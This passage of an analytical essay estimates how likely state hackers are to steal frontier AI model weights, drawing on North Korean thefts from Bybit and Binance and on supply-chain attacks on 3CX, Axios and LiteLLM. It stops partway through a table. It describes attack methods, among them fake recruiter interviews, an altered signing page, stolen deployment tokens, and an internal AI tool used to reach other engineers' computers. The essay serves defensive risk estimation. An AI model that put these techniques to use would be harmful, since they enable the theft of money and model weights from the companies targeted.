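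If thieves choose firms with weak defences, by contrast, an industry average can greatly overstate the risk to a well-defended AI developer. If 100 custodians suffer ten thefts in a year, each at a different firm, the average rate is 10 per cent. But if all ten fall on the 50 firms with the worst security, the rate is 20 per cent for those firms and zero for the other 50.

The hackers robbed both Bybit and Binance, which is enough to rule out adjusting the risk for well-defended firms to near zero. Two cases can't establish a rate for such firms, though, and even these two may have had worse security than their size suggests.

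A thief who wants money can give up on a well-guarded exchange and rob one of many others, but a state that wants a frontier model has only a few developers to choose from. Better security at one developer could still divert the attack to another, in which case the chance that at least one of them loses its weights would depend mostly on the least secure.

Thefts come in clusters when attackers reuse techniques. Once a new technique works, every firm with the same weakness is at higher risk until it fixes the problem. A rate averaged over several years will therefore be too low just after a new technique appears and too high once firms have adapted. Reuse also makes the simple calculation for repeated campaigns less reliable, because that calculation treats each campaign as independent. If one campaign fails because the firm has already fixed the weakness, the next campaign using the same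 technique will probably fail too.

### Whether AI developers could be next

All of the hackers' targets since 2014 have brought in money when robbed. Bank transfers and cryptocurrency are already money, or nearly so. For AI developers to become the next targets, North Korea would need a buyer for stolen weights or a use for them that justified the effort. It would also need techniques that work against AI developers at every stage, from the first break-in to getting the files out.

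North Korea may already have some of the access it would need to steal model weights. The Block's *North Korean crypto hacks escalate in record year of theft and laundering* (2025) reports that North Korean IT workers have used false identities to get inside AI, blockchain and defence companies. CertiK expects more of them to target AI. These workers can't necessarily reach model weights. Most are there for the salary, and their known thefts have been small. But a remote job at an AI company could give later hackers a way in, and the company might not find out for months.

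The earlier changes of target give little reason to expect North Korea to abandon cryptocurrency for AI. According to CertiK, the hackers left banks because banks had become harder to rob and exchanges were easier. The Binance theft suggests that cryptocurrency firms have not become similarly hard to rob. But North Korea could target AI developers as well. It used different teams to rob DeFi services and exchanges in 2026, and with thousands of hackers, it could assign another team to AI.

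This sequence of targets is very weak evidence of whether a state that doesn't need stolen money would go after AI developers. The thefts are better evidence of what happens once a capable team has chosen a firm and is willing to spend months getting in.

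## Thefts that went through a supplier: Bybit and the software supply chain

The hackers who robbed Bybit broke into Safe, a company whose free multisignature wallet Bybit used to store customers' ether, and took the money 17 days later. As far as investigators could tell, they never broke into Bybit itself. The theft was a supply-chain compromise, in which an attacker reaches a target by tampering with software or a service that the target trusts.

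### From a developer's laptop to an empty wallet

The Hacker News' *Hackers Stole $1.5 Billion in Bybit Heist* (2025) summarises an investigation by Safe and Mandiant into how the theft began. On 4 February 2025 a Safe developer downloaded what looked like a stock-investment simulator. The program contacted a web domain that was two days old, and the hackers gained control of the developer's laptop. They had probably persuaded the developer to download the program, but investigators can't be certain because the hackers later deleted their malware and command history. In earlier attacks TraderTraitor had approached developers on Telegram and asked for help with a faulty project.

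The developer was one of very few people with high-level access to Safe's account at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the cloud service that hosted its website. Logging in required a second proof of identity. The hackers got around this by stealing session tokens, which keep a user logged in after the identity checks. They matched their activity to the developer's working hours to avoid attention.

Bybit's executives used the wallet through a web page, and their browsers downloaded the page's code from Safe's AWS storage. On 19 February the hackers altered that code. Bybit hired the security firm Sygnia to investigate, and The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine* (2025) quotes its interim report. Sygnia found that the altered code acted only on transactions from two addresses, so the page worked normally for Safe's other users. One address was Bybit's wallet, and the other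 probably belonged to the hackers.

On 21 February Bybit began its routine transfer from the cold wallet to a warm one. The transfer needed three approvals, from the chief executive, Ben Zhou, and two other executives. Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025), in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, reconstruct what the altered code did next:

1. When a Bybit executive was about to sign, the code saved a copy of the genuine transaction.
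2. It substituted a different transaction and sent that one to be signed.
3. Once the executive had approved, it restored the genuine details but kept the signature, so the next signer's web page probably still showed the expected transfer.

Bybit's wallet was a program on the Ethereum blockchain with two parts. One part held the coins and stored the address of the other, which contained the rules for spending them. Once approved, the substituted transaction overwrote that address without moving any money. The wallet now followed rules written by the hackers, who could withdraw about 401,000 ether without another signature from Bybit.

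Two minutes after the malicious transaction, the hackers put clean code back on Safe's website. Zhou learned of the theft about half an hour after approving the transaction, when Bybit's chief financial officer called to say that all the ether was gone, according to Oman Observer's *A $1.5 billion hack* (2025), a syndicated New York Times report.

### Why the safeguards failed

Bybit kept its keys offline, required several signers and used software to screen withdrawals. None of these safeguards protected against an attack on the page where the executives read what they were signing.

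Keeping the keys offline didn't prevent the theft, because the hackers tricked the executives into using them to approve it. All three signers relied on the same web page, so one altered file could deceive them all, and their approvals were no more independent than Ronin's had been.

The last independent check was the hardware wallet, a small device that holds a signer's key and has its own screen. According to CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis*, Zhou said he confirmed the web address and the details on the page looked right, but he didn't check the data on his device before signing. He might have missed the problem even if he had checked. Rivas and colleagues show that the genuine and substituted requests would have looked much alike, because most of the data was unreadable to a person. The most important difference was a setting changed from 0 to 1, which let outside code act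 with the powers of Bybit's wallet. Bybit had approved a legitimate transaction with the same setting on 14 January.

Bybit's screening software looked for unusual transactions and withdrawals. It probably didn't monitor a supplier's laptop or changes to a supplier's web page, according to Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*.

Other checks might have stopped the theft. Rivas and colleagues suggest an internal service that compares every transaction with fixed rules, or a simpler wallet that can't run outside code. The Wilson Center suggests showing signers a preview of what a transaction will do and delaying large withdrawals. A delay built into the wallet would also have had to cover changes to the wallet's rules, because the hackers replaced those rules before withdrawing anything.

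Bybit also had some warning. *The $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025), written by the security firm Trail of Bits on the day of the theft, points to the thefts from WazirX in July 2024 and Radiant Capital in October 2024, in which attackers had likewise altered what signers saw. The firm wrongly guessed that the hackers had infected the Bybit signers' own devices, but it was right that the signers had been shown false information. An executive at Ledger, which sells wallet systems to companies, told the New York Times that Safe's product suited hobbyists better than an exchange holding billions. Ledger has a commercial interest in that opinion, but Zhou also said, "I should have paid more attention on this area."

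It is therefore hard to say whether Bybit was well defended. Bybit (2025) announced that two forensic firms had found no sign of a break-in on its systems. The Safe Ecosystem Foundation (2025) stated that outside researchers had found no flaw in Safe's source code or in its programs on the blockchain. Both statements may be true. An auditor who examined only Bybit's network in early February might have given it a good rating without learning that a developer at another company could change what the signers saw.

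### 3CX, JumpCloud and Axios

North Korean hackers had used this route before. In 2021 they broke into Trading Technologies, and from November that year its website offered an infected copy of X_Trader, a trading program it had discontinued in 2020. Trading Technologies counted 97 people who downloaded the infected copy, according to Zetter Zero Day's *Updates and Timeline for 3CX and X_Trader Hacks*. One worked for 3CX, an unrelated company that makes calling software for more than 600,000 organisations, and installed the program on a personal computer. The hackers stole the employee's work login, reached the servers where 3CX builds its software and added malware to the 3CX app.

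MITRE ATT&CK's *3CX Supply Chain Attack* (2025), an entry in a public catalogue of attacks, describes this as the first publicly reported case of one supply-chain compromise causing another. It links the operation to AppleJeus, the group that CertiK blames for the Drift theft. According to Zetter Zero Day's *Software Maker 3CX Was Compromised in First-of-its-Kind Threaded Supply-Chain Hack*, Trading Technologies said it had never supplied 3CX with software and had no relationship with it. If so, 3CX could have vetted all its suppliers and still missed the company the hackers came through.

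The hackers were interested in very few of 3CX's customers. The security company Kaspersky found their main backdoor on fewer than ten machines and noted that the hackers were particularly interested in cryptocurrency companies. Other security firms exposed the operation on 29 March 2023, the same month customers began downloading the infected app. By late April there was no evidence that the hackers had stolen any cryptocurrency.

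A few months later hackers broke into JumpCloud, which manages logins and devices for more than 200,000 organisations. The trade news site Cybersecurity Dive reports that Mandiant blamed a group that probably corresponds to TraderTraitor. JumpCloud said the attack had affected fewer than five customers and fewer than ten devices. Cybersecurity Dive also reports that the company declined to name the customers or say what data, if any, the hackers had taken. Any later theft from one of those customers would therefore be difficult to trace back to JumpCloud.

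The Axios compromise of March 2026 had a much wider potential reach. Axios is a free package of ready-made code that JavaScript programs use to exchange data over the web. Hackers took over a maintainer's account and published two infected versions on npm, a public registry from which programmers download packages. These versions were available for about three hours and installed a backdoor on Windows, macOS and Linux computers. *North Korea-Nexus Threat Actor Compromises Widely Used Axios NPM Package* (Larsen, Lenz and colleagues, 2026) attributes the attack to UNC1069, a North Korean group that steals for money.

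Axios normally gets more than 100 million downloads a week, or about 1.8 million in a three-hour window. The number of infected firms must be far lower, because many downloads are of older versions and automated systems download the same package repeatedly. Larsen and colleagues don't estimate how many firms the hackers infected or robbed.

| Supplier | Date of attack on customers | Potentially exposed | Known to have been singled out | Known to have lost money |
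|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3CX | March 2023 | Over 600,000 organisations | Fewer than ten machines | None by late April 2023 |
| JumpCloud | Mid-2023 | Over 200,000 organisations | Fewer than five customers | None publicly named |
| Safe | February 2025 | In theory, all users of its multisignature wallet | Bybit | Bybit, $1.46 billion |
| Axios | March 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | No published count |

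One of the four compromises led to a known theft, but that doesn't make the success probability one in four. Investigators examined Safe because the money had already been stolen, and the table omits any compromise that nobody discovered.

The 3CX case is still useful as a rare public record of an apparently failed campaign. Malware sent to thousands of customers is likely to reach one who notices it. Hackers can lower that risk by being selective, as they were at Safe, where the altered code was online for two days and apparently nobody noticed.

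### When a supplier matters more than a firm's own security

Suppose a firm has a 1 per cent chance each year of a theft through its own systems. It also has ten suppliers, each with a 2 per cent chance of being compromised in a year, and one compromise in ten leads to a theft from the firm. If these risks are independent, the firm's total risk is about 3 per cent. Halving the risk from its own systems lowers the total only to about 2.5 per cent. If one careless supplier has a 20 per cent chance of being compromised instead of 2 per cent, the total rises to about 4.7 per cent, and that supplier contributes more risk than the firm's own systems.

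Since the start of 2025, North Korea has carried out three thefts of more than $300 million each from cryptocurrency exchanges. Two of them, from Bybit and Bitget, went through a supplier.

A firm can't do much about how often its suppliers are hacked, but it can reduce the chance that a hacked supplier leads to a theft. Bybit could have used a second system to check what its executives were about to sign. A weak supplier is most dangerous to a firm that acts on whatever the supplier sends without checking it. An estimator should therefore ask what a hacker could do with control of each supplier, and give little weight to the number of suppliers.

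### Suppliers to AI developers

Cloud providers have the most direct access to model weights, because a developer that trains or runs a model on rented computers has to put the weights on them. A large cloud provider presumably has much better security than Safe did, but a thief who gained enough access to its systems might not need to break into the developer's.

Package registries offer a less direct route to the weights. Programmers and automated systems at AI developers constantly install outside code, and malicious code can usually do whatever the account that installs it is allowed to do. Contractors may have accounts on a developer's systems, which a thief could use to get further in. Data vendors, which supply training examples and human ratings, normally don't need the weights, so a break-in at one would be more likely to expose training methods, unless its staff also had accounts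 at the developer.

The Axios compromise reached at least one frontier developer. OpenAI disclosed that an automated workflow had downloaded and run an infected version, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Identifies Security Issue Involving Third-Party Tool Axios* (2026). The workflow had access to the certificate that OpenAI uses to sign its Mac apps, including ChatGPT. A thief with that certificate could have passed off a fake app as genuine. OpenAI found no evidence that anyone had accessed user data or compromised its systems or intellectual property. It replaced the certificate, although it concluded that the hackers probably hadn't obtained it, partly because of when the malware ran and when the certificate entered the workflow, according to the security company Penligent.

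This is the closest link between North Korea's hackers and a frontier developer in any of these cases. Malware from a North Korean group ran in a workflow that OpenAI used to sign its apps, and timing seems to have been one reason that it did so little damage. To steal model weights, the hackers would still have had to find them, gain access to them and copy terabytes of data out. They may not have known that they had reached OpenAI.

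A second case from the same month involved LiteLLM, a free package that lets a program use models from many AI companies through one interface. It therefore often handles the secret keys to several companies' services. Larsen and colleagues report that a group called TeamPCP tampered with packages linked to LiteLLM and to the security tools Trivy and Checkmarx. The infected packages stole passwords and keys, which the group used for extortion. Larsen and colleagues warn that hundreds of thousands of stolen secrets could be circulating after this and other recent attacks, and that thieves could use them to compromise more suppliers.

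TeamPCP isn't North Korean, and an FBI notice of July 2026 calls it a "cyber criminal group". The LiteLLM compromise therefore belongs in an estimate of how often hackers compromise AI developers' suppliers, but not in a count of attacks by North Korea or other states. If criminals can tamper with a popular AI package, a capable state probably can too. Neither the LiteLLM nor the Axios compromise is known to have led to a theft of weights, so both are mainly evidence about the first stage of an attack.

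### Correlated exposure

Firms that use the same supplier have correlated risks, because one compromise can expose them all. After the Bybit theft, the founder of the security firm SlowMist said the hackers could in theory have robbed anyone who used Safe's multisignature service, according to CryptoSlate's *Bybit exploit tied to Safe developer machine vulnerability*.

Correlation makes a base rate less certain. If 50 exchanges use the same wallet service and none suffers a theft in a year, the reason may be that nobody hacked the wallet service. As evidence about theft through that supplier, the year is closer to one observation than to 50. An estimator who counts it as 50 independent firm-years will understate the uncertainty.

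Correlation also changes a forecast for a group of firms. Suppose five AI developers each have about a 4 per cent chance of having their weights stolen this year. The table compares three possible sources of that risk, assuming a compromise of the shared supplier leads to theft from all five.

| Source of each developer's risk | Chance that at least one loses its weights | Chance that all five do |
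|---|---|---|
| Entirely separate | 18.5% | About 1 in 10 million |
| Half separate, half from a shared supplier | 11.4% | About 2% |
| Entirely from a shared supplier | 4% | 4% |

The expected number of thefts is about 0.2 in every row, so the risk to one developer is 4 per cent whatever its source. The chance that a state steals weights from at least one of the five depends on how much of the risk is shared. Multiplying 4 per cent by five gives 20 per cent, which is nearly right if the risks are separate but five times too high if they are entirely shared. When the risk is shared, however, a single success could give the thief every leading model.

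The assumption that one compromise leads to five thefts is extreme. The hackers targeted a handful of customers at 3CX and JumpCloud, and robbed only one at Safe. An estimator can allow for this by splitting the shared risk into the yearly probability that someone compromises the supplier and the probability that a particular developer then loses its weights. The second probability may be tiny for an ordinary customer of a hacked supplier, but it should be higher for a frontier developer, because a thief looking for weights would target frontier developers just as the hackers targeted cryptocurrency firms.

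The founder of the security firm Phylax told The Block that the hackers could have used their access to Safe to attack anyone, but waited for a very profitable transfer because the trick would work only once. That may be why Bybit is the only known victim. A theft of $1.46 billion was certain to set off an investigation, and Safe rebuilt its systems afterwards. Copying weights leaves the originals in place, so a thief who did it quietly could keep their access to a supplier and use it to steal from several AI developers.

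## Thefts that went through employees: Binance in October 2026

The hackers who robbed Binance got in by deceiving its engineers. On 3 November 2026, five days after the theft, the company published a report on how they did it. *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes the report at length. According to *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026), the hackers spent five months getting into employees' computers. Binance's security team caught them in the first month, but they came back through a different employee.

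Almost all the evidence comes from Binance, which would rather look like the victim of a brilliant attack than of an ordinary one, so the parts of the November report that embarrass the company are probably the most reliable. Binance's account also changed. Its *Security Incident Update*, published hours after the theft, said the company suspected one compromised laptop. Binance later mentioned "additional points of breach", according to Claims Journal's *Binance Hackers Used Fake Job Interviews in $6.3 Billion Heist* (2026), and the November report describes three compromised engineers. The hackers also destroyed log records, according to Roberts's *Binance will survive the $6.3 billion hack* (2026), so Binance may not know everything they did.

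### A tampered download in June

In June an engineer on Binance's wallet team, called Engineer A in the report, searched online for a popular AI coding tool. The engineer clicked a malicious advertisement and installed a tampered copy of Homebrew, a program for installing other software on Macs. Binance's security team noticed the infection, replaced the computer and changed all of Engineer A's credentials.

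After the computer was replaced, the hackers still knew what Engineer A did and who else worked on the wallets. The episode would look like a successful defence if they had given up then, but they didn't.

Binance had its best early chance to stop the campaign in June, when it knew that someone had infected the computer of a person who worked on its wallets. It could have treated everyone on the wallet team as a likely target, watched their accounts more closely and limited what anyone could do with the credentials on the team's laptops. But in October, Engineer A's computer held a credential powerful enough to start the theft.

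### A false recruiter in September

Engineer B was looking for a new job. After seeing from Engineer B's profile that the engineer worked at Binance, someone posing as a project director made contact in September through a genuine recruitment platform. A supposed HR representative held the first interview and shared a social media account full of personal photos and videos to build trust. Someone posing as the chief executive of a nonexistent company held the second interview over a chat app and, near the end, asked Engineer B to download a coding test onto a work computer.

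Setting up the test ran hidden code, which replaced part of a legitimate development tool with a malicious version. That version connected to a server the hackers controlled. Binance calls this "zero-day" malware. The term usually refers to an attack on a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about, but Binance seems to mean only that its security tools didn't recognise the program. The Korea Herald's *Binance says fake job interviews, AI tool used in $6 bln theft* (2026) quotes the company describing the malware as "undetected by endpoint tools" (the security software on employees' computers).

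Engineer B could have stopped the campaign by reporting the approach, but that would have meant telling Binance about the job search. The hackers' disguise therefore made a report less likely. Refusing to use a work computer would have helped too, although the 3CX hackers started from an employee's personal computer.

Tyler Reguly of the security company Fortra told Muncaster that employers should expect staff to interview for other jobs on company time. Reguly thinks they need to limit what a work laptop can download and run, and what its user is allowed to do, but concedes that developers' laptops are among the hardest devices to lock down without getting in the way of work. Programmers download and run unfamiliar code every day, so a rule strict enough to block the false coding test might also have stopped Engineer B from doing much of the job.

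### An internal AI tool on 20 October

At least 20 days after infecting Engineer B's computer, the hackers used it and an internal AI tool to take over the computers of Engineer A and a third wallet engineer, Engineer C, which put Binance's wallets at risk.

Onchain Diary's *Binance Hack*, an article on a small cryptocurrency site, points out that Binance doesn't explain how the hackers used the tool. They could plausibly have used it in at least two ways. Companies often connect internal AI tools to documents, code and other systems. If Binance's tool had wider permissions than Engineer B, the hackers could have used Engineer B's login to make it do things that Engineer B couldn't. Or if the tool passed files or code between employees, the hackers could have planted something malicious for the other two engineers to run.

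Binance lists "compromised internal AI tooling" among the hackers' techniques, which fits either explanation. After the theft, Binance rebuilt the tool and changed who could access what through it, which suggests that one employee had been able to access too much.

Hackers moving from one employee's computer to another's normally need a new password or flaw each time, and every attempt gives the security team a chance to notice. A tool already connected to many employees' systems can remove much of that work, and its activity may look like normal use. Binance could have stopped the campaign at this point by giving the tool no more access than the person using it had, or by requiring a second approval before it touched a wallet engineer's computer.

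The hackers then waited nine days. By the time they struck, they had been inside for at least four weeks, apparently without anyone at Binance noticing.

### The signing service on 29 October

Engineer A's computer held a token for deploying containers, which are packaged programs that run on a company's servers. The hackers logged in to Engineer C's computer and used the token to deploy a container inside Binance's wallet systems. They then ran a script that got the signing service to authorise transfers to their own addresses.

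| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 17:15 to 19:56 | The hackers log in to Engineer C's computer, deploy the container and start the script |
| 20:05 to 20:09 | Five hot wallets send 233.46 million XRP; others send about 970,500 SOL and 44.2 million OP |
| Next | A hot wallet sends 18,270 bitcoin, worth roughly $1.4 billion |
| 23:56 | The last unauthorised transfer, of 2,961.9 ether, goes through |
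| 00:10 on 30 October | Binance cancels the hackers' remaining permission over an Ethereum wallet |

Binance's report puts the first transfers about 15 minutes earlier than Chainalysis's reconstruction does. Onchain Diary puts the login at 20:05, which would have left Binance almost no time to react, but Muncaster quotes the earlier times directly from Binance's report. If those are right, the hackers may have been active for almost three hours before any coins moved.

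Binance found no evidence that the attackers had obtained a private key. They didn't need one, because the signing service accepted requests from their container. The attackers at Bybit and Bitget didn't need a private key either.

Several ordinary controls might have stopped the theft at this point. Binance could have required a second engineer to approve any new container in the wallet systems, or made deployment tokens expire quickly. The signing service could have checked each large transfer against a customer's request, or capped the amount sent per hour. Binance may have had some of these controls, since Roberts refers to "layers of permissions" that the hackers had to get around. After the theft, Binance cancelled engineers' credentials and tokens and strengthened the risk controls on its wallet service, which suggests it thought both had been too weak.

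Binance did limit the theft by keeping most of its coins outside the hot wallets that the hackers emptied. Onchain Diary uses a figure of $171 billion for Binance's total holdings, and on that figure the thieves got less than 4 per cent. At Bybit, by contrast, they emptied a cold wallet.

### Why coins kept leaving after Binance suspended withdrawals

Binance suspended withdrawals for almost two days, but coins kept leaving one of its Ethereum wallets because the hackers no longer needed Binance's systems to move them.

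An Ethereum feature called EIP-7702 lets the owner of an account give a program permission to act for the account. The owner signs the permission once, and the program can then move the account's coins without another signature. According to Onchain Diary, the hackers used the signing service to give their own program partial control over a hot wallet. Suspending withdrawals stopped Binance from sending coins, but the permission remained valid, so the Ethereum network still carried out the hackers' instructions.

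To cancel the permission, Binance had to produce a new signature from the same wallet. It couldn't do so quickly because the wallet used multi-party computation, a safeguard against theft in which several computers each hold part of a key and have to sign together. Staff had to work out on the spot how to do this.

The hackers' permission lasted until 14 minutes after the final transfer. A faster response would probably have saved only a small part of the money, since most of it was gone in about 20 minutes, according to TRM Labs. A rehearsed procedure for cancelling permissions would still have helped, and a rule against granting them to unknown programs would have helped more. Twenty months earlier, the Bybit thieves had also gained lasting control of a wallet, by changing the code it ran.

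### Whether the theft was avoidable

Roberts, an editor at *Fortune*, wrote the day before Binance published its report. He considers cryptocurrency companies "typically excellent at security" and notes that they hire people with backgrounds in military intelligence and computer science. By all accounts, he writes, the hackers showed "extraordinary skill and knowledge". He concludes that if North Korea can rob Binance, it can also find victims among banks and government agencies. (*Fortune* discloses that Binance supplies some of its cryptocurrency price data.)

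Shah (2026) takes the opposite view in the title of an analysis for CSIS, a Washington think tank, *The Largest Crypto Heist in History Could Have Been Avoided*, and asks what it will take for policymakers to wake up to such threats. Traina (2026), in *Stablecoins saved the day when Binance was exploited for $6.3B*, also blames the custodian and says the blockchain worked as intended. Traina runs a company that sells wallet infrastructure, so he has a commercial reason to distinguish the custodian from the blockchain. Binance said in its report that the theft "should not have happened", but a company apologising to its customers has little choice but to say so.

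*Learning the Hard Way* (Fischer, 2026) makes a different criticism, that cryptocurrency is especially vulnerable because thieves can launder it more easily than ordinary money. Fischer is policy director of Better Markets, which campaigns for stricter financial regulation. She sets aside whether the industry's defences are as good as those of large banks. Her argument helps explain why hackers choose exchanges but has little bearing on whether Binance could have kept them out.

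The November report supports part of each side's argument. The hackers got in by ordinary methods, fake job interviews and disguised developer tools. Both were among the 57 suspected North Korean threats that Binance says it blocked in 2026, so the company already knew about them. The later steps took more skill, because the hackers had to write malware that Binance's tools missed, find a route to the wallet engineers and understand the signing service well enough to empty wallets on several blockchains within minutes.

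Binance's co-chief executive, Richard Teng, said the hackers used "AI techniques". Roberts found no evidence that AI agents carried out the theft, but he thinks its speed suggests that the hackers used AI to improve their methods. If he is right, a less experienced team may soon be able to carry out a similar theft.

To carry out the theft, the hackers had to get onto a laptop, reach the wallet engineers, find a powerful credential and get the signing service to approve their transfers. Stopping them at any one of those steps would have prevented this theft, and judging by the report, Binance could have done that with ordinary controls. It is much less certain that Binance could have kept the same hackers out for good, because after losing their access in June, they tried someone else.

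A made-up example shows why that matters for defence. Suppose each of the four steps has a 50 per cent chance of success. Hackers who get one try at each step would complete all four about 6 per cent of the time. But approaching employees takes little effort, so suppose the hackers get three tries at the first step and one at each later step, where a failure would probably expose them. Their chance rises to about 11 per cent. Training that halves the chance of success of each approach to an employee would lower it to about 7 per cent, while halving the chance of success at any one later step would lower it to about 5.5 per cent.

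Binance's size and its success in June are reasons to take the case seriously as evidence about well-funded firms, but Binance's weaknesses were mostly in the later steps. The theft is therefore better evidence about an AI developer where a single stolen engineer's token is enough to deploy software to sensitive systems than about one that requires several people to approve each deployment.

### North Koreans in remote jobs

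North Korean IT workers who take remote jobs under false identities deceive employers instead of employees. They are real programmers, and some alter their photos or video with AI. Someone in the employer's country often receives the company laptop and keeps it switched on at home, so the worker can control it from abroad and appear to be local.

One such helper, Christina Chapman of Arizona, was sentenced in July 2025 to eight and a half years in prison. According to the US Justice Department, her operation involved more than 300 American companies and brought in over $17 million.

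Even security companies have hired such workers. KnowBe4, which trains other firms' staff to recognise online deception, disclosed in July 2024 that it had hired a software engineer who turned out to be North Korean. The applicant had passed four video interviews and a background check. The engineer's new laptop began loading malware as soon as it arrived, and KnowBe4's security team cut it off the same evening. The company said it had lost no data.

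A false worker gets a real login without hacking anything, so they are hard to detect with tools that look for break-ins. But a new remote employee usually starts with limited access and may need months to earn more, which may be one reason the known thefts by false workers have been small. A false recruiter can choose an engineer who already has useful access, or who works with people who do.

The two schemes could also support each other. The June infection helped the Binance hackers mainly by showing them who worked on the wallets. A false employee with access to a staff directory and a few internal chats could supply the same information without installing malware. An estimate that includes only false employees with access to model weights would miss that risk.

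### What AI developers have in common with Binance

Three conditions made the Binance campaign possible, and AI developers share all of them to some degree.

Engineers at AI companies are easy to approach. The companies compete hard for staff, so messages from unknown recruiters are common, and a coding test is a normal part of applying for a technical job. Many engineers name their employer and speciality on public profiles. A hacker could use those profiles to find the people who work on the systems that store or run a model, much as the false project director picked out Engineer B. Security training can make some employees more careful, but the hackers need to fool only one of the others.

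Some engineers at AI developers also have powerful credentials on their laptops. To run a model for customers, a developer has to load its weights onto servers, and someone has to be able to update the software there. If one engineer's token is enough to do that, a thief who steals it might deploy a container that reads the weights, as the Binance hackers deployed one that requested transfers. The thief would still have to copy the weights out. Developers differ in how many people hold such credentials and in what else those people need before they can use them. Both matter more than the number of engineers who could fall for a fake interview.

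AI developers may be more exposed than Binance was through their internal AI tools. They build these tools and presumably use them for more of their work, including writing code and running experiments on the same computers that hold the weights. Someone who has stolen a researcher's login can use an agent to do anything it can do for the researcher. Restricting the agent to the researcher's own permissions would reduce the risk but make the agent less useful for work that involves several teams. A developer could test its exposure by giving its security staff the login of a junior engineer with no access to weights and seeing how far they could get using only the company's AI tools.

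## Turning counts into a yearly probability per firm

To turn a list of thefts into a yearly probability per firm, an analyst divides the number of thefts by the number of firm-years in which they could have happened. An exchange that operates all year contributes one firm-year, and one that closes at the end of June contributes half. Deciding which thefts and firms to count is harder than the division, and it has to be done before seeing the result, because someone who adjusts the definitions while counting can get almost any answer.

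### Fixing the event and the population

Suppose we count thefts of at least $100 million from custodians, from 2022 to 2026, that either a government or two analytics firms blame on North Korea. That minimum is ten times the one used to compile the list of thefts. It leaves fewer cases, but the victims are closer in wealth to frontier AI developers. Thefts that large are also hard to miss, so the count can start two years before the MSMT's list does.

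Nine thefts clearly qualify: Ronin and Harmony in 2022, DMM Bitcoin and WazirX in 2024, Bybit in 2025, and Drift, KelpDAO, Bitget and Binance in 2026. Up to three more might qualify. One is another 2024 theft on the MSMT's list, worth roughly $300 million, which counts only if the victim was holding other people's coins. The other two are Poloniex and HTX/Heco (an exchange and a linked blockchain), which CertiK's *DPRK Crypto Threats Report* names among TraderTraitor's victims without giving sums. The report also names Atomic Wallet, whose users lost about $100 million in 2023, but that theft doesn't qualify because Atomic Wallet is an app whose users keep their own keys, not a custodian.

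Counting only thefts by North Korea excludes few of the largest thefts but most of the smaller ones. White (2026), in *It's always North Korea*, writes that the country is behind almost every cryptocurrency theft on the scale of Binance's. But Chainalysis counted 303 thefts of all sizes in 2024 and blamed North Korea for only 47 of them, according to finews.asia. An estimate of the risk of theft by anyone, with no minimum size, would therefore start from a count more than six times as high.

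A firm can lose $100 million only if it holds that much, so the minimum also limits the population to exchanges, bridges and other custodians with at least $100 million in their care. No single register covers them all. I assume 300 here, though the true number could easily be half or double that. Over five years, 300 firms give 1,500 firm-years.

The largest exchanges are easier to count. If the class is the twenty largest at the start of each year, it contributes 20 firm-years a year, or 100 over the five years. The few remaining weeks of 2026 make almost no difference. The ranking should come from the start of the year because a theft can change it. The Record reported that DMM Bitcoin's owners had to shut the exchange down after the theft and sell its assets to another company. A count based on exchanges that are open today would leave out both DMM Bitcoin and the theft.

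Bybit, Bitget and Binance belong in the top twenty. DMM Bitcoin and WazirX, which mainly served customers in Japan and India, probably don't. The other four victims were bridges or DeFi services.

### From a count to a probability

Two formulas do most of the work:

rate = thefts ÷ firm-years

yearly probability = 1 − e^(−rate)

The rate has to be converted into a probability because it is an average number of thefts, and a firm can suffer more than one in a year. If we divide the year into n short periods, each with a chance of theft equal to rate ÷ n, the chance of no theft all year is (1 − rate ÷ n)^n, which approaches e^(−rate) as the periods get shorter. The yearly probability of at least one theft is therefore 1 − e^(−rate). The conversion makes little difference at low rates, since a rate of 3 per cent gives a probability of 2.96 per cent. A rate of 0.5, or one theft every two years,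 gives a probability of 39 per cent.

The formula assumes that the rate is constant and that one theft doesn't affect the chance of another. Neither assumption is quite true of these hackers. For example, a successful theft can pay for the next one. TRM Labs' *North Korea Stole 76% of All Crypto Hack Value in 2026* (2026) traces some of the money that financed the KelpDAO attack to an earlier TraderTraitor theft from the exchange BtcTurk.

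Small counts also need an interval, because a rate that produced five thefts could easily have produced three or eight. The usual method starts with a distribution of possible rates and updates it with the count. The Jeffreys prior is a standard starting distribution designed to favour no particular answer, and it effectively adds half a theft to the count. After k thefts in T firm-years, the updated distribution is a gamma distribution with a mean of (k + 0.5) ÷ T, and its middle 90 per cent is the 90 per cent interval. In a spreadsheet, GAMMA.INV(0.05, k+0.5, 1/T) gives the lower end, and replacing 0.05 with 0.95 gives the upper end.

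Suppose there had been five thefts among the twenty largest exchanges in eight years. Twenty exchanges over eight years make 160 firm-years, so the simple rate is 5 ÷ 160, or 3.1 per cent a year. With the extra half theft, the mean rate is 5.5 ÷ 160, or 3.4 per cent, and the 90 per cent interval runs from about 1.4 to 6.1 per cent. Converting these rates to yearly probabilities changes them by less than 0.2 percentage points. The top of the interval is more than four times the bottom, even though the interval accounts only for chance and not for mistakes in attribution or a badly chosen reference class.

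Adding half a theft to the count matters most when the count is zero. It gives twenty exchanges that went eight years without a theft a mean rate of 0.3 per cent a year, rather than a rate of zero, which would imply that they could never be robbed.

### All custodians and the twenty largest exchanges

For all 300 custodians, nine thefts in 1,500 firm-years give a yearly probability of 0.6 per cent, with an interval of 0.3 to 1.0 per cent. For the twenty largest exchanges, three thefts in 100 firm-years give 3.4 per cent, with an interval of 1.1 to 6.8 per cent. Size therefore seems to raise the risk more than fivefold, as it would if the hackers preferred rich targets.

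The figure for all custodians depends heavily on the assumption that there are 300 of them. With 150 custodians it would be 1.3 per cent, and with 600 it would be 0.3 per cent. Adding the three doubtful thefts, still assuming 300 custodians, would raise it only to 0.8 per cent. A better count of custodians would therefore improve the estimate more than deciding which doubtful thefts to include.

The figure for the largest exchanges is the better starting point for a frontier AI developer, but it depends on only three thefts.

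The probability of a theft is also much lower for one firm than for a whole group. At a mean rate of 3.5 per cent each, the twenty largest exchanges should together expect 0.7 thefts a year, which is an even chance of at least one. People who see news of a huge theft almost every year may therefore overestimate the risk to any one exchange.

### How far the answer moves

The table changes one choice at a time, starting from the twenty largest exchanges.

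| Class | Thefts | Firm-years | Yearly probability | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
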